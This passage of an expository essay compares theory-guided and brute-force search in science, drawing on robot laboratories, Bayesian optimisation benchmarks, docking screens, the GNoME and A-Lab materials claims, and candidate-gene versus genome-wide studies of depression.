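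The team reported on nine hypotheses, most of which the system had ranked highly. The effect on resistance was in the predicted direction for three, in the opposite direction for three, and unclear for three. Random guessing would be expected to do as well on the six clear cases. Several of the effects were still new to science, including some that went against the prediction. One of the three successful predictions, that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid, came from data the system had collected while testing an earlier hypothesis, so learned guidance contributed to it.

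### Eve: when to stop screening

Eve, the robot that followed Adam, searches for drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, gave it a library of about 14,400 varied compounds. They tested the compounds on yeast in which they had replaced an essential enzyme, DHFR, with the version from a parasite or from humans. A promising compound stops the growth of yeast with the parasite's enzyme but not of yeast with the human one.

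The robot Eve starts by screening a random part of a compound library, whereas drug companies normally screen the whole library. It retests the hits at several doses to remove false positives, then fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from the short chains of atoms it contains. Eve uses the model to choose the next batch, favouring compounds whose predicted activity is high or very uncertain, and updates the model with the results. In one trial it screened 4,800 randomly chosen compounds and then chose three batches of 96.

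Williams and colleagues wanted to find out when selecting compounds is worth the money. This required thousands of rounds, too many to run physically, so they screened the entire library once and used the recorded results to simulate the rounds. They calculated the net benefit of selection as the money saved on untested compounds, minus the value of any missed hits and the cost of the extra rounds. For one malaria parasite, the best policy was to test between a third and a half of the library.

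Whether selection pays depends on the cost of each test and the value of a hit. Suppose, using invented prices, that Eve skips 8,640 compounds that cost $2 each to test, spends $2,280 on extra rounds and misses five hits. It saves $15,000 before counting the missed hits, so selection pays only if each missed hit is worth less than $3,000. If each test cost 20 cents, the savings would not cover the extra rounds. Selection usually did better over the range of costs that Williams and colleagues tried, and its advantage was greatest with expensive compounds and fast rounds. They expected the advantage to grow with library size.

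These savings come from guidance learned during screening. Eve first tested a random sample of compounds, and its model started with no data on which structures block DHFR. Williams and colleagues mention that simulating how compounds fit the target might have given a better screening order, but they did not try it. People had supplied theory earlier by choosing DHFR, which existing malaria drugs target.

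The study's main drug discovery came from a separate library of about 1,600 approved drugs. Eve screened every compound in it because the team thought the library too small for selection to be worthwhile. One hit, the anti-cancer compound TNP-470, inhibited the DHFR of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to inhibit the human enzyme.

Fast tests can also reduce the need for theory when the search space is large. BacterAI works out which of 20 amino acids a bacterium needs, a problem with more than a million possible combinations (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Technology Networks' *AI Could Enable 10,000 Robot-Led Microbe Experiments Per Day* reports that BacterAI mapped the metabolism of two mouth bacteria with no baseline information. At 10,000 experiments a day, testing every combination would take only about 105 days per species.

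### Bayesian optimisation

Eve uses a form of active learning similar to Bayesian optimisation, which many closed-loop laboratories use to find the best recipe or design. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of every untried experiment and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and a fixed rule combines the two into a score.

Suppose the model predicts a yield of 70 for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 2, and 60 for another, with a standard deviation of 15. A rule that adds two standard deviations to the prediction scores them 74 and 90, so the program tries the second. If the result is poor, the uncertainty around that recipe shrinks and the first becomes the better choice. The usual starting model assumes little more than that similar recipes give similar results, so nearly all of the guidance comes from the experimental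 results.

King notes that such laboratories typically aim to optimise something or to learn a predictive model. Success then means finding a good material, which a program can do without any explanation of why the material is good.

### How much faster than random?

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much these programs save, using two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the guided method needs. The enhancement factor compares the best results of the two methods after the same number of experiments.

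Random search is a convenient baseline because its progress is predictable. The chance that n random experiments all miss the top 1% of recipes is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 experiments. A method with an acceleration factor of 6 would reach the same odds in about 12.

Adesiji and colleagues found a median speed-up of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. They describe this as the average speed-up over random sampling, but their list of 33 results also includes comparisons with grids, people and other algorithms. The 19 comparisons with random search have a median of 5. A selection of the results shows how much the baseline matters.

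| Task | Faster method | Reference method | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive metal films | Bayesian optimisation | Random search | 100 |
| Battery electrolytes | Bayesian optimisation | Random search | 6 |
| Battery electrolytes | Random search | Human choice | 1.3 |
| Choosing a synthesis temperature | Bayesian optimisation | Human choice | 1.3 |
| Tough structures, target set by the grid's best | Bayesian optimisation | Grid | 18 |
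| Tough structures, target set by the optimiser's best | Bayesian optimisation | Grid | 56 |

The last two rows describe the same study and differ only in the target. Gongora and colleagues searched for the toughest design of a printed structure called a crossed barrel. Their grid had 600 designs, each tested three times, and both factors appear to be based on all 1,800 tests. Testing each design once would have cut both factors by two-thirds, but the results would have been noisier.

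A large acceleration factor can also accompany a small improvement. In the same study, the enhancement factor was only 1.2. The optimiser reached a good design much sooner than random search, but on this problem random search soon finds designs nearly as good. The enhancement factor cannot exceed the ratio of the best possible result to the median one, so a high value may depend more on the material than on the algorithm.

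Across the studies, the optimiser's advantage over random search peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random search kept improving while the optimiser had little left to find. The acceleration factor tended to be higher in problems with more variables.

The published figures probably overstate the gains from guided experiments. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 articles on these laboratories, but only 40% reported a benchmark, and researchers whose optimiser barely beat random search had less reason to publish the comparison. Most of the benchmarks also reused old data, and only seven of the 33 acceleration factors came from physical experiments with both the optimiser and the method it was compared with.

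### When knowledge speeds up the search

One of those seven isolates the value of a theory. In a later study of crossed barrels, Gongora and colleagues ran Bayesian optimisation with two starting models. One contained predictions from finite element analysis, a computer simulation of how a structure deforms under load, and the other contained no information about the structure. The search that started with the simulation's predictions needed a tenth as many experiments. Both searches learned from their results, so this gain is in addition to any gain from learning.

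The factor of 10 excludes the resources used for the simulation. If the uninformed search needs 100 tests and the informed one needs 10, the simulation gives a net saving as long as it uses fewer resources than 90 tests.

Few other results separate the two sources as clearly. The review gives a single factor of 61 for work on solar cells that used Bayesian optimisation both with and without expert knowledge. A-Lab, a robot laboratory for inorganic materials, combined computed predictions, published recipes and active learning. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) compares methods that used the phase of each sample, meaning how its atoms were arranged, with selection by uncertainty alone. After 100 rounds, two of the phase-based methods were expected to find values 1.8 and 2 times as high as those found by random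 sampling, and phase information gave an advantage over uncertainty alone in the long run. The decision to use phase data, which came from the experiments themselves, was based on materials science.

Adesiji and colleagues describe another test of prior knowledge, in which 50 chemists competed with an optimiser to raise the yield of a reaction, choosing from experiments whose results were already on record. In the first five experiments, the chemists achieved yields 15% higher than the optimiser's, so a laboratory that could run only five would have done better with a chemist. By the fifteenth experiment, the optimiser's average had passed theirs, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

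Giving the chemist's knowledge to the optimiser might work even better. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) tested this on standard mathematical functions instead of in a laboratory. Students looked at a plot of a function for two minutes and then gave their preferences, which a second model used to learn what they knew. The optimiser found good values much faster with their help. But the students had just seen the answer, so their knowledge was bound to be roughly right, whereas an expert on a new material may be confident and wrong.

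*How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024) found that even occasional expert advice during a search can speed it up, but left trials in real drug and materials discovery to future work. It also suggests letting experts see the results before they advise, so that they can correct a mistaken belief. Their advice would then draw on the results as well as prior knowledge.

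### When it slows the search

Weichert, Ernis and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, report a case where prior knowledge was a hindrance. They wanted a plastic for food bags, made from new and recycled polypropylene, a filler and an additive that makes it tougher. It had to flow at a certain rate when molten and be stiff and tough enough. Engineers had already run 25 experiments of their own design, two of which produced a plastic that met the stiffness and toughness requirements.

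Weichert and colleagues gave the optimiser 25 experiments too, along with a model built from 50 older experiments and the suppliers' data sheets. This raised the number of variables from four, the proportions of the ingredients, to 11. The optimiser could not propose any recipes, because none of the older experiments had produced a plastic that was both stiff and tough enough, and the model predicted no chance of one. Two attempts to work around this each produced only one recipe that was tough enough. The team then removed the data sheets and the older experiments, and the optimiser proposed more acceptable recipes than the engineers had.

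Even accurate data sheets could do harm, because the model had to estimate the effects of seven extra variables from a few dozen examples. The ingredients were fixed, so their properties could not help the optimiser choose between two recipes. The older experiments steered the search away from the region where the good recipes were.

This is weaker evidence than a laboratory comparison, because nobody made the optimiser's recipes. A statistical model predicted how each would turn out, and Weichert and colleagues replaced that model when they simplified the optimiser. The new model learned only from the engineers' 25 experiments, and its predictions had larger errors on average. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the change of model.

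## Screening molecules and materials: hit rates and disputed discoveries

The robot laboratories chose among hundreds or thousands of experiments, so a team could sometimes run them all and see how many experiments guidance had saved. Drug and materials researchers often face millions or billions of candidates. They rank these by a computed score and test a few of the highest-scoring ones, so they rarely find out how the others would have performed.

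### Docking against brute force

Docking is a computer method for predicting which small molecules will bind to a protein. It takes the protein's three-dimensional structure and tries each molecule in many positions and shapes inside one of the protein's pockets. It scores every fit, mainly from the electrical attraction and the contact between the two surfaces, and keeps the molecule's best score. The structure and the physics are the theoretical prior. The brute-force alternative is high-throughput screening, in which robots add every compound in a library to the protein and measure the effect.

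Doman, McGovern and colleagues (2002), in *Molecular Docking and High-Throughput Screening for Novel Inhibitors of Protein Tyrosine Phosphatase-1B*, tried both methods on PTP1B, an enzyme that weakens the body's response to insulin. They counted a compound as a hit if a concentration below 100 micromolar halved the enzyme's activity.

| | High-throughput screening | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Library | About 400,000 company compounds | About 235,000 commercial compounds |
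| Tested in the laboratory | About 400,000 | 365 |
| Hits | 85 | 127 |
| Hit rate | 0.021% | 34.8% |
| Concentration needed by the strongest hit | 4.2 micromolar | 1.7 micromolar |

The docking hit rate was over 1,600 times as high, which Doman and colleagues round to 1,700. Docking also found more hits in total, with about a thousandth as many laboratory tests.

The enrichment is less certain than the hit rates because the two methods screened different libraries and nobody tested a random sample of the commercial compounds. The choice of library can't explain the whole result, since that would require over a third of the 235,000 commercial compounds to inhibit the enzyme. But if 1% of them did, the enrichment would be only 35-fold.

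The effective thresholds may have differed too. A first high-throughput screen usually tests each compound once, at a single concentration. At 10 micromolar, for example, a compound that needs 100 micromolar to halve the enzyme's activity will reduce it by only about 9%, which is easy to miss. A list of 365 compounds is short enough for a team to measure each one properly.

Some hits may also have been false. In the same year, McGovern, Shoichet and colleagues found that many hits from both kinds of screening were molecules that clump together and block many different enzymes. When only 0.02% of compounds are true inhibitors, the prior-odds formula implies that a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about five false hits for every true one.

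The two methods found very different compounds, and the same happened with the bacterial enzyme IspE. *IspE Inhibitors Identified by a Combination of In Silico and In Vitro High-Throughput Screening* reports that one of the docking hits was an aminothiazole. The laboratory's library of about 6,000 compounds contained 185 aminothiazoles, but none of them was a hit. Only 17 had the same two positions free as the docking hit, and all 17 carried other groups that the docking model predicted would fit badly. A brute-force screen can test only the compounds in its library, and this library did not contain a suitable aminothiazole.

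### Billions of molecules

Docking can cover far more molecules than a laboratory can. *vScreenML v2.0* puts the usual limit of biochemical screening at about 2 million compounds, while one supplier, Enamine, offers to make any of about 29 billion to order. Laboratories can test up to a billion compounds at once by attaching a DNA label to each, but many of the apparent hits stop working when chemists remake them without the label.

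Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, measured how the hit rate varies with docking score. They docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, then made and tested 549 of them, including some with mediocre and poor scores. The hit rate fell almost steadily as the scores got worse. This is better evidence for docking than the PTP1B comparison, because every molecule came from the same library and was tested the same way.

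Later experiments kept the docking method and enlarged the library. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against CB2, a receptor involved in pain and inflammation. The larger library had about 370 times as many molecules and about 200 times as many high scorers. Its hits bound more tightly, and some activated or suppressed the receptor at nanomolar concentrations, which none of the smaller library's hits did. But the team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. If a fifth of all such molecules were hits, a sample of 34 could easily contain from three to 11 hits.

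In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025) docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. An earlier screen had docked 99 million and tested 44. The hit rate doubled. The number of inhibitors rose about 50-fold, mostly because they tested 35 times as many molecules. When they drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate stabilized only once a sample contained several hundred molecules.

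A doubled hit rate is a modest gain from a library 17 times as large. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods for Drug Safety and Efficacy* notes that the best docking scores improve with the logarithm of library size, but that larger libraries are also more likely to contain artefacts, molecules that score well because of a weakness in the scoring.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these molecules in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking*. They rescored top-ranked AmpC candidates with other physical models, including a more careful treatment of the surrounding water, and flagged those that no longer scored well. They then made and tested 128 molecules. None of the 39 flagged molecules measurably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did. A second theory therefore removed bad candidates that the first had ranked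 highly, apparently without losing many good ones. Excluding the flagged molecules raised the hit rate from 40% to 57%, but the true benefit could be larger or smaller, because the 40% depends on how many flagged molecules Wu and colleagues chose to include.

Even docking takes a lot of computing time at this scale. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of purchasable molecules that chemists have listed individually at nearly 100 billion. Since researchers usually look only at the top 0.01% or less, several programs now dock a fraction of the library and use the scores to decide what to dock next. This guidance is learned, but it is learned from docking scores, so it inherits all their artefacts.

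### How GNoME found 2.2 million crystals

Materials researchers similarly screen crystals that nobody has made. They use density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation, to calculate a proposed crystal's energy, then compare it with the energies of rival compounds. Suppose a crystal AB has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom, and an equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃, which contains the same atoms, averages −0.95. AB should not break down into those two compounds because its energy is lower. If its energy is also lower than that of every other possible mixture of the same atoms, AB counts as stable and is said to lie on the convex hull.

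*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searched for stable crystals in two ways. The first replaced some or all atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element. The substitution rules favoured elements that tend to replace each other in known compounds, but the team loosened them to allow less obvious swaps. This produced over a billion candidates. A neural network that represents a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours predicted the candidates' energies, and the team then checked the most promising ones with DFT.

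The second route started from chemical formulas alone. Another network predicted which formulas were likely to give a stable crystal. For each of those formulas, the program generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms and used DFT to relax each one into a low-energy structure. Both routes used theory, but the second used much less of it to arrange the atoms.

After each round, the DFT results became training data for the networks. The share of candidates from the substitution route that passed the DFT check rose from under 6% in the first round to over 80% in the last. A formula passed if any of its 100 arrangements was stable, and the pass rate for formulas rose from under 3% to 33%. Merchant and colleagues put the rate in earlier work at about 1%. The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable relative to earlier databases. About 380,000 of them remained stable when they were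 also compared with one another.

A hit here is a DFT result and doesn't require anyone to make the material. The network was trained on DFT results and its predictions were checked with DFT, so a hit rate of 80% mainly shows how well the network learned to predict DFT results. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated some of the crystals with a more accurate version of DFT, and about 84% of those with two or three elements still came out as stable. This is a useful check on the stability calculations, but both versions describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero.

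### Stable, but new or useful?

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked through the first 250 entries of one published list and ten random entries from the main database of 384,870. They found little evidence of predicted crystals that were credible, new and useful.

About 11% of the entries are impractical because they contain elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium, which are highly radioactive and in some cases available only in tiny amounts. Others are implausible, such as TbSmF₃₀, which has far more fluorine than its two metal atoms could bind and contains loose fluorine molecules.

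A larger number of entries look new only because of how DFT represents a crystal. In many real crystals, two similar elements share one kind of position at random. For example, magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in a wide range of proportions. DFT cannot place three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom at one position, so the program arranges whole atoms in a regular pattern. The pattern usually has lower symmetry than the random mixture, so a database can list it as a different crystal. One familiar mixture can produce several of these apparent discoveries because its atoms can be arranged in different patterns. Four atoms of each element can fill eight positions in 70 ways, although symmetry makes many of them equivalent.

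Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this throughout the database. The four most common symmetry types, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common symmetry types among known crystals lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Many of the predicted crystals also have separate positions for rare-earth metals so similar that heat would almost certainly mix them, so these entries repeat materials chemists already have.

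All ten of the randomly chosen entries had the same basic structure as a known crystal. Ten is a small sample, so as many as a quarter of the entries could still have no such match. A new composition within a known structure can also be worth finding. Cheetham and Seshadri called one of the ten impressive, judged the proposed compositions broadly credible and expected the database to contain some real novelties. They wanted the developers to build in more chemical knowledge, such as the near-identical behaviour of zirconium and hafnium, and to compare the predictions with known crystals. Widdowson and Kurlin, in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, also call for automatic duplicate checks before anyone claims a material is new.

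Maginative's *Google DeepMind Unveils GNoME to Use AI to Accelerate Material Science* mentions 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that nobody had demonstrated a function for any of the entries. The lithium conductors they saw also contained elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage.

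In 2024, Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (Merchant and colleagues had counted 736). These cases show that some predictions are realistic. But those scientists had not needed GNoME to make the materials, and the count leaves the points about disorder and use unresolved.

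### The A-Lab's 41 materials

On the same day as the GNoME paper, *Nature* published an apparent demonstration that a robot could turn such predictions into real materials. Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers made two more by reheating samples themselves.

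The team chose targets from crystals that DFT calculations predicted to be stable or within 10 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom of stability, and dropped those they found in two collections of published experiments. For each target, a program trained on about 33,000 published procedures suggested up to five recipes based on similar materials. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. If no recipe gave a target yield above 50%, an active-learning program tried others.

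That program combined theory with the laboratory's own results. According to the supplement to Szymanski and colleagues' paper, the early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ all formed the same two phosphates, which would release only 8 meV per atom in reacting to form the target. The program switched to ingredients whose reactions it had not yet recorded. These formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom in forming the target, and the yield reached 75%.

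Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of them as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of these:

- In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly.
- In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
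- In 24, there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known.
- In three, the compound itself was already in the standard database of known crystals.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is an example of the third error. The prediction put magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which should add peaks to the X-ray pattern, but the measured pattern had none of them. The crystal's repeating unit measured 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214) to nickel oxide (4.172), as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. Heat also favours such a mixture. At 1,000 °C, completely random mixing lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom, three times the margin that the A-Lab team allowed when choosing its targets.

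For other compounds, X-rays could not have shown whether the A-Lab had made its target. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of the compound give nearly identical patterns. The disordered version has been in the literature since the 1980s. The A-Lab had looked for evidence that fitted its target, but to claim a new compound it also needed to rule out the known alternatives.

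Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they say their own fits could be improved. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but said the paper still showed what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the results.

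| | Compounds considered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 targets | 41 made, described as novel |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 43 products, two made with human help | None new |
| Correction, 2026 | 57 targets | 36 made, four inconclusive, 17 not made |

The 36 in the correction differ from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted as full successes. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. It therefore still claims that the robot usually made something with the right composition and basic structure, but it no longer claims to have discovered new materials.

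A small disagreement about novelty remains. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of many targets, often as disordered compounds, but none for CaNi(PO₃)₄, which Leeman and colleagues classed as a known disordered material. Szymanski and colleagues think it probably belongs to a known family. Leeman and colleagues found no error in only one full success, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that needed a change of recipe. Other researchers described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

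### From a high pass rate to a useful material

A search can find few new or useful materials even if most of its candidates pass the computed test. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 candidates pass the DFT check, chemists can make half of those, one in 20 of the products is new, and one new material in 100 has a use. The search then yields 20 new materials and, on average, 0.2 useful ones. Raising the pass rate from 80% to 100% would add five new materials, while doubling the share of products that are new would add 20. These invented figures illustrate why a better check for disorder could help more than a better energy model.

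The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. Eleven of them reacted too slowly, which a stability calculation does not predict. Three others probably failed because of errors in DFT. DFT gave LaMnO₃, a common compound, far too high an energy, which made a neighbouring target look stable when it probably is not.

The evidence that theory raises the hit rate comes from docking. In the D4 experiment, researchers tested molecules that ranked both high and low under the theory, and in the AmpC artefact study they tested molecules they had accepted and rejected using a second theory. The PTP1B project compared theory with brute force, but the two approaches also used different libraries and probably different effective thresholds. When researchers enlarged the docking libraries, they kept the theory the same. GNoME's hit rate rose from 6% to 80% mostly through learning during the search, and researchers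 used DFT to evaluate candidates throughout.

The A-Lab did not vary the theory either, although Szymanski and colleagues take its success rate as evidence that DFT can identify materials worth trying to make. DFT predicted that 50 of its 57 targets would be stable and the other seven nearly so, and the computed energy had no clear relation to success within that narrow range. A direct test would add targets that DFT predicts to be clearly unstable, try the same number of recipes for every target, and have crystallographers judge the products without knowing the predictions.

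## Whole fields compared: genetics and drug discovery

Geneticists and drug companies have used both theory-led and wide searches for decades, testing thousands of real hypotheses. Genetics allows the cleaner comparison because researchers could later test the genes chosen on theoretical grounds and all the other genes in the same people.

### Candidate genes and genome-wide scans

People's DNA differs at millions of positions. To find out whether one of these variants affects a disease, geneticists compare how often it occurs in people with and without the disease.

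In a candidate-gene study, researchers test one or a few genes that biological theory links to the disease. The most popular candidate for depression was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells and that many antidepressants block. The gene also contains a stretch of repeated DNA with a short and a long version, which laboratories could cheaply tell apart. Early studies linked the repeat to depression, but replications gave inconsistent results. In the early 2000s, Caspi and colleagues offered the explanation that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version. Their paper had over 8,000 citations by 2018.

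A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests common variants across the whole genome, often millions of them, without using theory to pick out likely ones, and reports those that pass a very strict threshold. This is close to brute-force generation, although people still decide what counts as the disease and which variants to measure.

### Where the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ comes from

Geneticists set the threshold with the Bonferroni correction, which requires knowing the number of independent tests. That number is smaller than the number of variants, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

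*The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* sets out the arithmetic. In people of European descent, testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests. Rounding up to a million gives

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

*Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* also estimated a million tests for Europeans but two million for Africans, which would halve the threshold. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) estimated a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ from British data. They note that the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁸ predates all of these estimates. The people who first proposed it had assumed that humans have 100,000 genes, about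 five times too many.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium derived its significance threshold from prior odds in 2007. It assumed that 10 of a million regions affect a disease and that a study has a power of 0.5, meaning it detects half of them. It wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported finding was true. Passing a test multiplies the prior odds by the power divided by the false-positive rate α, so the consortium needed 10⁻⁵ × 0.5/α = 10, which gives α = 5 × 10⁻⁷. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, virtually all of the 21 associations the consortium reported have since replicated.

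Most of the findings that the stricter convention narrowly excludes are real. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated the effect of relaxing the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Of the additional regions found, 18% were false positives in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% in studies of more than 120,000.

### Eighteen genes for depression

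Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 candidate genes for depression on far more people than the original studies included. Researchers had studied each gene for depression at least ten times between 1991 and 2016. The team registered its analysis plan in advance. Its data covered 621,214 people and came from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people, and an international consortium's genetic scan for depression. Each analysis included between 62,138 and 443,264 people.

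For sixteen of the genes, most studies had focused on one variant. Border and colleagues tested each of these variants against up to eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity. They also ran 32 tests per variant for interactions with hardships such as childhood abuse. They set the significance threshold at 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrects for the number of variants but not for the many tests on each one. About two of the roughly 635 tests should have passed by chance alone. Only one did, for a variant of the gene COMT that changed current severity by less than 2%.

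Poor measurement is an unlikely explanation. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by 66%. Simulations showed that the study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for a typical candidate-gene study to find, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been assigned by coin toss.

Border and colleagues also tested the 16 strongest findings from the consortium's scan against lifetime diagnosis in UK Biobank. Three passed the 0.003 threshold, within the range of two to seven that the researchers had expected given how small the effects were. None of the 16 candidate variants passed for lifetime diagnosis.

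In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), senior author Matthew Keller stresses that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants, each with a tiny effect. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that scans have now linked dozens to hundreds of regions of the genome to depression.

### Weak theory, small samples or lenient thresholds?

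The samples were too small for any theory to succeed. The strongest variant in the consortium's scan raises the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and a study would need about 34,100 people to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. The median sample in a review of 103 candidate studies of gene–environment interactions was 345. A study of that size would detect the variant about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate of false positives for a variant with no effect. A positive result was therefore almost no evidence of a real effect, however well the researchers had chosen the gene.

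The threshold of 0.05 was also too lenient. Dudbridge and Gusnanto point out that it is reasonable only when the odds against a hypothesis are no worse than about 10 to 1. Under the Wellcome Trust's assumption of 10 true regions in a million, passing a test with 80% power at the 5% level raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 6,250. A theory would have to enrich the candidates more than 6,000-fold to make a positive result as likely to be true as false. A stricter threshold would have removed most of the false findings, but studies this small would then have found almost nothing.

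Selective reporting hid the problem. In the same review, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them. Pooling the published studies did not correct this. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists pooled results for 26 candidate genes. Seven were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce one or two. Border and colleagues tested five of those seven, and none passed.

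To judge the theory itself, Border and colleagues compared the candidates with all other genes in the same people, using the same test. The 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than the rest, so the theory had produced no detectable enrichment, though a set this small could hide a modest one. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* reports the same result for the most-studied schizophrenia candidates. Larger samples and a stricter threshold would have prevented the field's false positives, but they would not have improved the choice of candidates.

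The serotonin theory was still useful for finding a drug target, since drugs that block the protein made by SLC6A4 relieve depression in many patients. A theory can help researchers choose where to intervene even if it doesn't predict which inherited differences cause the illness.

### Candidates that held up

One candidate gene, DRD2, which encodes a dopamine receptor, may really be associated with depression. When Border and colleagues combined all the common variants in each gene, DRD2 passed even a genome-wide threshold in the consortium's data, but not in UK Biobank.

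For other diseases the record is better. Siontis, Patsopoulos and Ioannidis (2010), in *Replication of past candidate loci for common diseases and phenotypes*, checked earlier candidates against 100 genome-wide studies. Few had replicated, but those that had were important and had large effects. One copy of the ε4 version of APOE, for example, roughly triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease, an effect large enough for small samples to detect. *Collaborative meta-analysis* (2009) tested 150 candidate genes for osteoporosis in 19,195 people and found that nine were associated with bone density. That is a low hit rate, but probably much higher than a random list of genes would have had.

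Plant geneticists already knew many genes that affect when thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) flowers. In *Linkage and Association Mapping of Arabidopsis thaliana Flowering Time in Nature*, the 50 strongest results of a genome-wide scan lay near these genes 4.1 times as often as chance would predict. For candidates that also lay in regions identified by breeding experiments, the figure was 7.4 times.

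An enrichment like this also limits the false discovery rate. Suppose known flowering genes make up 1% of the genome but 5% of a scan's results. Chance can account for only about a fifth of those matches, so at least four-fifths should be real. *"Missing" G x E Variation Controls Flowering Time in Arabidopsis thaliana* used this reasoning to accept candidate genes at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, where the false discovery rate among the candidates was below 20%. The more lenient threshold was justified because the scan results had first shown how well the theory predicted associations. Depression researchers had applied a lenient threshold without checking this.

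### Target-based and phenotypic drug discovery

In target-based drug discovery, a company first picks a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that it believes drives a disease. It then looks for a drug that acts on that target, for example by docking. In phenotypic discovery, researchers test compounds on cells, tissues or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, whatever the mechanism.

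Swinney and Anthony (2011) classified the 259 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008. They focused on the 75 first-in-class drugs, which worked by a new mechanism. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the small-molecule drugs in this group and target-based work 17, although the industry had concentrated on targets. Target-based work did better among the 164 follower drugs, producing 83 compared with 30 from phenotypic screening, which makes sense because the first drug in a class has already shown that the target matters.

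Swinney and Anthony suggested that knowing only a drug's target is too little theory to predict the drug's effect. Two drugs can bind the same protein equally tightly but have different effects, depending on how long they stay attached or whether they block the protein or partly activate it. A screen on living cells tests the combined effect of these properties.

Three years later, Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann of the drug company Novartis extended the period to 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion.

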